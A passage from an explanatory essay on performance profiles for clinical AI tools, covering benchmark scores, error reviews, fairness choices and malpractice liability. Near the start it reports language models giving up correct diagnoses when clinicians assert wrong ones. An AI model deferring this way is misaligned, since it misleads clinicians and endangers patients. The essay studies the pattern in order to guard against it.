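The last column, calculated from the published percentages, works like a likelihood ratio. When GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis, she learned almost nothing, because it would have switched even if she had been wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning switched less often, but when it did, that was much stronger evidence that she was right. It kept the wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician was right, so its continued disagreement should not have worried her much.

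The ratios apply only to arguments like those in the test, where both sides had supporting reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician explained her wrong one, and 74% of the time when she asserted it without giving reasons.

Clinicians are safest when they enter the facts first, read the model's answer and only then add their opinion. Otherwise they may count their suspicion twice, once when they type it and again when the model returns it as a conclusion. The radiologists who treated CheXpert's output as independent of their own reading made a similar mistake, but their opinions could not alter that output.

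### Scores by task and specialty

Test collections for medical language models, known as benchmarks, are a natural source of figures for each task. OpenAI released one called HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It covers three kinds of work: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these overall scores:

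| Tested | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 by itself | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians' own answers | 43.7 |

The first two rows involve the same model, but the product built around it scored 11 points higher. A hospital therefore needs figures for the product it is buying. OpenAI designed the benchmark and tested its own models on it, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison.

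About a third of the conversations behind the score of 59.0 came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included a high proportion of difficult ones. The score therefore doesn't mean that 59% of answers to ordinary questions are right. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that in more ordinary use, OpenAI's physician advisers rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate in 6,924 conversations before release. The remaining 0.4% matter most for a profile. If most of them involved children's drug doses, a paediatrician would want to know, but she can't learn that from either overall figure.

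### Classifying errors and reviewing failures

A performance profile is more useful when it separates the kinds of error in open-ended answers, because each kind calls for a different response. Korom and colleagues asked their physicians to say what was wrong with each diagnosis, for example that it was probably incorrect, too vague, more specific than the evidence allowed, or missing a second condition. A clinician can narrow down a vague diagnosis herself, but she won't notice a missing condition unless she looks for it. Lopez and colleagues instead sorted errors by the harm they could cause, which helps a clinician decide which answers to check first.

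Categories like these cover errors that somebody thought to look for. Hospitals may learn about others from individual cases. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss a death or complication without assigning blame and decide what to change. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar conferences for clinical AI, including for near misses. A clinician would record on a form what she typed, what the model answered, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators would add technical details such as the model version.

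The reviewers then classify the failure in four steps. In one of the paper's examples, a patient needs more methotrexate, a drug for which taking a weekly dose every day can be dangerous:

- **Trigger:** the medication history is incomplete, and an outside pill bottle suggests daily use.
- **Mechanism:** the model accepts the outside information and overlooks the danger.
- **Clinical pathway:** it recommends a prescription that could cause severe harm.
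- **Corrective action:** the hospital adds an automatic check on how often patients take the drug, and a pharmacist reviews risky refills.

Two clinicians classified five such examples and agreed on all 20 entries. This is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable, because the examples were illustrations and the raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Case reviews can't supply error rates, since nobody counts the occasions when the model handled methotrexate correctly, but they can suggest what a profile should measure. A hospital could write 50 more methotrexate questions, with and without a misleading pill bottle, and measure how often the model fails.

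### Keeping up with new versions

A hospital would have to repeat such tests often because the models change. The figures for AI Consult describe GPT-4o in the first half of 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.4 to clinicians, and on 16 November 2026 it announced another update in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Pennic (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that the update added agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Luna that can operate other software. None of the figures for how clinicians' notes steer a model comes from these newer versions, which may be better or worse in that respect.

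Researchers who follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models, should give the results of any update and explain how users should handle poor-quality input. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) includes a completed copy of the checklist. Following it would help readers see which version a study tested, but later versions would still need testing.

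A full profile of every version would take a lot of work. Suppose a hospital wants error rates for all 40 combinations of five specialties, four tasks and two languages. If the true rate is about 20%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 answers for each combination, or 10,000 in all. The Nairobi study needed 108 physicians to rate little more than half that many visits. A hospital could more realistically test the few combinations where errors would do the most harm and keep the questions to reuse with each update.

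Other language models could do some of the marking. Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, the same rating forms as the physicians, and both agreed with individual physicians at least as well as physicians agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. They recommend that physicians check a sample of the ratings, which would matter most for questions on which the two models might miss the same problem.

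## Fairness and legal liability once a weakness is known

A radiologist who follows the invented tool for every patient will miss 8 ill patients per 1,000 in group A and 90 per 1,000 in group B, the patients with implants. Once she knows this, she could order the further test for every patient with an implant whom the tool clears. That would avoid the misses in group B, but 650 of every 1,000 patients with implants would have to take a test that most patients in group A do not have to take.

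Group B does worse than group A under either policy, but testing does them much less harm than following the tool. If we count a test as one unit of harm and a missed case as 30, as in the earlier example, following the tool would cause 2,700 units of harm per 1,000 group B patients, and testing would cause 650. Relying on the tool less for these patients treats them better than relying on it equally for both groups. They still benefit less from the tool than other patients do, and the radiologist can't change that by reading its outputs differently.

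To judge whether a tool harms the group it performs worse for, a hospital also has to compare the tool with the care those patients would get without it, because a performance gap between groups doesn't show harm. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that AI models often outperformed human practitioners but lost this advantage in socioeconomically disadvantaged groups, where they were not significantly worse than the practitioners. It adds that matching local practitioners may not be good enough where local care is under-resourced.

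### Disclose, repair, restrict or withdraw

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) sets out three choices for developers whose tool works badly for an under-represented group. They can delay its release until it works for everyone, release it to everyone, or release it only to the groups it serves well. For a tool already in use, the equivalents are to withdraw it, keep it with a warning, or restrict it.

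Vandersluis and Savulescu's example of justified restriction is a prognostic model for breast cancer that Cambridge researchers built from the records of almost a million women. The researchers left out men, who have about one case for every 100 in women. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that men were no worse off than before, and that a model trained on so few of them could have given dangerous predictions. Withholding the model from women until it worked for men would have been "levelling down", making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off.

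*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) shows that that kind of equality can benefit no one. A developer can narrow a gap by replacing some of the better group's outputs with coin tosses. For the invented tool, doing this to about 36% of group A's outputs would lower their accuracy to group B's 77% without helping anyone with an implant.

Withdrawing the tool protects group B from its errors, but restricting it to group A does too, and lets group A keep using it. Withdrawal makes more sense when a hospital can't tell which patients belong to the weak group, as with some of the clusters that slice discovery finds. Vandersluis and Savulescu also favour delay in that situation.

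If the tool still does more good than harm for the group it performs worse on, they would keep it available with its sensitivity and specificity for that group, which amounts to a performance profile. This requires enough data to calculate the figures. Google's DermAssist, an app for identifying skin conditions, drew criticism because only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its underlying model, and one of the 4,146 used to validate it, came from patients with the darkest skin type. With one validation sample, a developer could honestly disclose only that the model is untested on these patients.

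Fixing the weakness would be better than any of these, but developers can reply that they often can't fix a known failure without causing others. This reply has some merit. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues strongly against levelling down, but it accepts that real improvement can be slow and expensive, may need new data, and is not always possible for a well-designed system.

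The reply is incomplete, though, unless the developer says what the new errors would be and who would bear them. Suppose a lower threshold for patients with implants raised the tool's sensitivity from 70% to 90% and cut its specificity from 80% to 50%. Per 1,000 patients, it would miss 60 fewer cases and raise 210 more false alarms. Accuracy in group B would fall from 77% to 62%, so the developer could truthfully say that the repair caused more errors than it removed. But if each false alarm led to needless treatment, counted as three units of harm, and each missed case counted as 30, the repair would add 630 units of harm and prevent 1,800. The choice would be harder if the new errors fell on group A.

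Disclosing a weakness or restricting a tool's use takes developers little effort. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that companies allowed to sell a version for the majority, with a vague promise about everyone else, may give even less attention to minorities. They want regulators to check that there is a scientific reason for leaving a group out and that the developer has a plan to include it. Published weaknesses need similar follow-up, or developers may leave the warning in place and stop trying to fix the tool.

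### When the group is an ethnicity or a sex

Few people would object to a radiologist who distrusts a negative scan because a metal implant visibly obscures part of the image. Ethnicity, by contrast, is usually a stand-in for whatever causes the tool's errors, such as skin pigment, the hospital where patients were scanned or how often doctors had recorded their illnesses correctly. *Generalization* warns that selecting patients for AI by social and cultural categories, rather than biological ones, could perpetuate past injustice.

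Vandersluis and Savulescu apply their argument to melanoma, which is about 30 times as common in light-skinned patients as in dark-skinned ones. Melanoma is rare in dark-skinned patients, as breast cancer is in men, but poor access to care and mistrust caused by past research abuses may also have kept these patients out of the data. They still think it would be wrong to give dark-skinned patients a tool that harms them. They see a strong case for offering the tool only to light-skinned patients if it would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, while giving the excluded group easier access to doctors and urgently collecting the missing data. They say this case is harder to make than the one for breast cancer and depends on large benefits to light-skinned patients that nobody has yet proved.

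*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), guidance from the US HHS Office for Civil Rights, gives two examples that help separate good adjustments from bad ones. The first is the pulse oximeter, a sensor that can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour. The guidance suggests training staff to look for other signs of respiratory trouble in these patients, which means relying on the device less for one group. The second is an equation for kidney function that gives a different result when the doctor selects "Black", and has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists. The guidance suggests using an equation without race instead.

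The first adjustment corrects a known measurement error and gives patients more attention, while the second changes the estimate by racial category and gives patients less care. Adjusting reliance by ethnicity or sex is easiest to defend when the gap is well established, no more direct feature is available, and the group does better than it would under equal reliance. A doctor who can judge skin tone should use that instead of ethnicity. She should be most cautious about discounting positive outputs for an ethnic group, because an error in the profile would then deny patients treatment they need. Such an error could arise from a result like that of the Stanford audit, which left unclear whether the model or the doctors had misjudged Hispanic patients' risk.

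The federal rule behind this guidance bars hospitals and other federally funded providers from discriminating through decision support tools. According to AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, it also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk. An implant is not on that list, so a hospital could meet the duty to look for risky tools without finding the invented tool's weakness. The health department, HHS (2026), said in June that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions but that its core protections remained.

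In applying this rule, the Office may consider whether the provider had received information from the developer about possible discrimination, according to its letter. A hospital that has read about a gap therefore has less excuse for doing nothing. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* reports that the department declined requests to make developers share this liability or bear it themselves.

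### How mock jurors responded to error rates

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused an injury. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's output affects judgments about whether the care met that standard. They asked lay adults to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682 participants).

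The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. In one there was no AI. In two the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in two it had found it. One version of each pair gave an error rate for the AI:

$$\text{False omission rate} = \frac{\text{missed cases}}{\text{all negative outputs}} \qquad \text{False discovery rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all positive outputs}}$$

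These are the negative and positive predictive values subtracted from 100%. The invented tool has a false omission rate of 2% and a false discovery rate of 43%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
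| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found the abnormality, but it didn't clearly change when the AI had missed it. Stating either of the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it shifted opinion in the radiologist's favour by only 6 or 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people per version.

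Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, so a radiologist who contradicts it looks careless. Telling jurors the AI's error rate reminds them that it makes mistakes too. Hindsight may add to the impression of carelessness. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the expert who missed it.

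This explanation fits the 50% false discovery rate better than the 1% false omission rate, which makes the AI look almost perfect. Participants may have thought that a bleed missed by such a reliable tool must have been hard to see. The 50% rate is also a weaker excuse than they seem to have thought, because half of the flagged patients do have a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already visible, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag. Baird worries that fear of blame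 discourages radiologists from disagreeing with an AI, which leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

Both experiments used short written stories, without opposing experts or jury deliberations, and their error rates were averages over all patients. If a radiologist had cleared a patient with an implant, the defense lawyer would want to quote the invented tool's overall false omission rate of 2%, while the patient's lawyer would quote the same profile's 14% rate for patients with implants.

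### Following a tool where its weakness was documented

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the closest experiment on the reverse case, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from about 1,350 who passed checks on their understanding. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose and whose patient was then harmed, and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

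| | Doctor accepted the AI's advice | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| AI advised a non-standard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Participants were more lenient towards doctors who had followed the AI, even though its advice turned out badly. But they had been told that the AI had all the relevant approvals, and had not been told that it performed poorly for patients like the one described. A documented warning about such a weakness could take away much of that protection.

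There are few real cases. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 51 court decisions about injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. In one, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, doctors followed heart-screening software that had classified a young adult as normal despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case against the doctors go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the output or reached the right conclusion themselves.

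Mello and Guha also note that because AI performs differently in different groups, patients find it hard to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for them. It seems fairly safe to infer that a profile listing the patient's group would make this easier to prove, though how much easier would probably depend on whether the doctor had seen it. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello imagines a nurse whose patient dies after a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert, and asks what the hospital had told its nurses about the tool's performance. A warning on the screen would be much stronger evidence against the nurse than a table in a manual.

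She might reply that her colleagues ignored the warning too, but Mello points out that this defence is getting weaker. The latest *Restatement* of American malpractice law, an influential summary that does not bind courts, measures doctors against what their profession regards as competent, even if common practice falls short of it.

However, following the tool would not always be careless, even for a patient in a group where it performs poorly. If a radiologist had estimated only a 5% chance that a patient with an implant was ill, sending him home after a negative output would have been the right decision, even if he turned out to be ill. She would have to convince a court that 5% was her estimate at the time, which is one reason to follow Mello's advice to record why a clinician accepted or rejected an output.

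### Who ends up responsible

The objection to disclosing a weakness is that it turns a fault in the product into a mistake by the doctor. Once the developer has published the weakness and the hospital has passed it on, a busy clinician who forgets it gets the blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians already risk absorbing blame in this way. Lawton, who is in charge of clinical AI at a group of English hospitals, declares as a conflict of interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

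Under the law of England and Wales, a patient can sue a doctor for negligence much more easily than a software company for a defective product. To sue the company, the patient would have to identify the defect, and software supplied without hardware may not count as a product at all. The hospital normally pays for its doctor's negligence, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit harms doctors professionally and personally even when someone else pays, while the developer has little incentive to fix the problem.

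Contracts can shift responsibility the same way. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because its licence left the final decision to the doctors. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests that describing a tool in marketing and training as an aid to independent judgment could reduce the risk of litigation. A developer could go further and warn that "performance may vary between patients", which might help it in court but would not help a radiologist decide when to rely on the tool.

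The objection is convincing against vague warnings like that one but weaker against specific ones, because keeping the weakness secret would not have protected the doctors in *Sampson*. They faced trial over an output they had no particular warning about. Ignorance might help a doctor's defence in some cases, but the patient would have been better off if the doctor had known.

Disclosure also leaves evidence of what the developer and the hospital knew. Lawton and colleagues say a hospital may itself be sued for failings such as poor staff training, and a hospital that had read about a weakness and told nobody would presumably be easier to sue. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate contracts under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. An error caused by a known weakness that the hospital ignored could count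 as either kind, so the contract needs to specify who pays for it.

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for harm from an AI system. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

A hospital can itself act on the profile and so take on some of the responsibility. It could automatically order the further test whenever the invented tool clears a patient with an implant, unless the radiologist records a reason not to. If the order failed to go through and an ill patient went home, the hospital would struggle to argue that the radiologist should have remembered the test.
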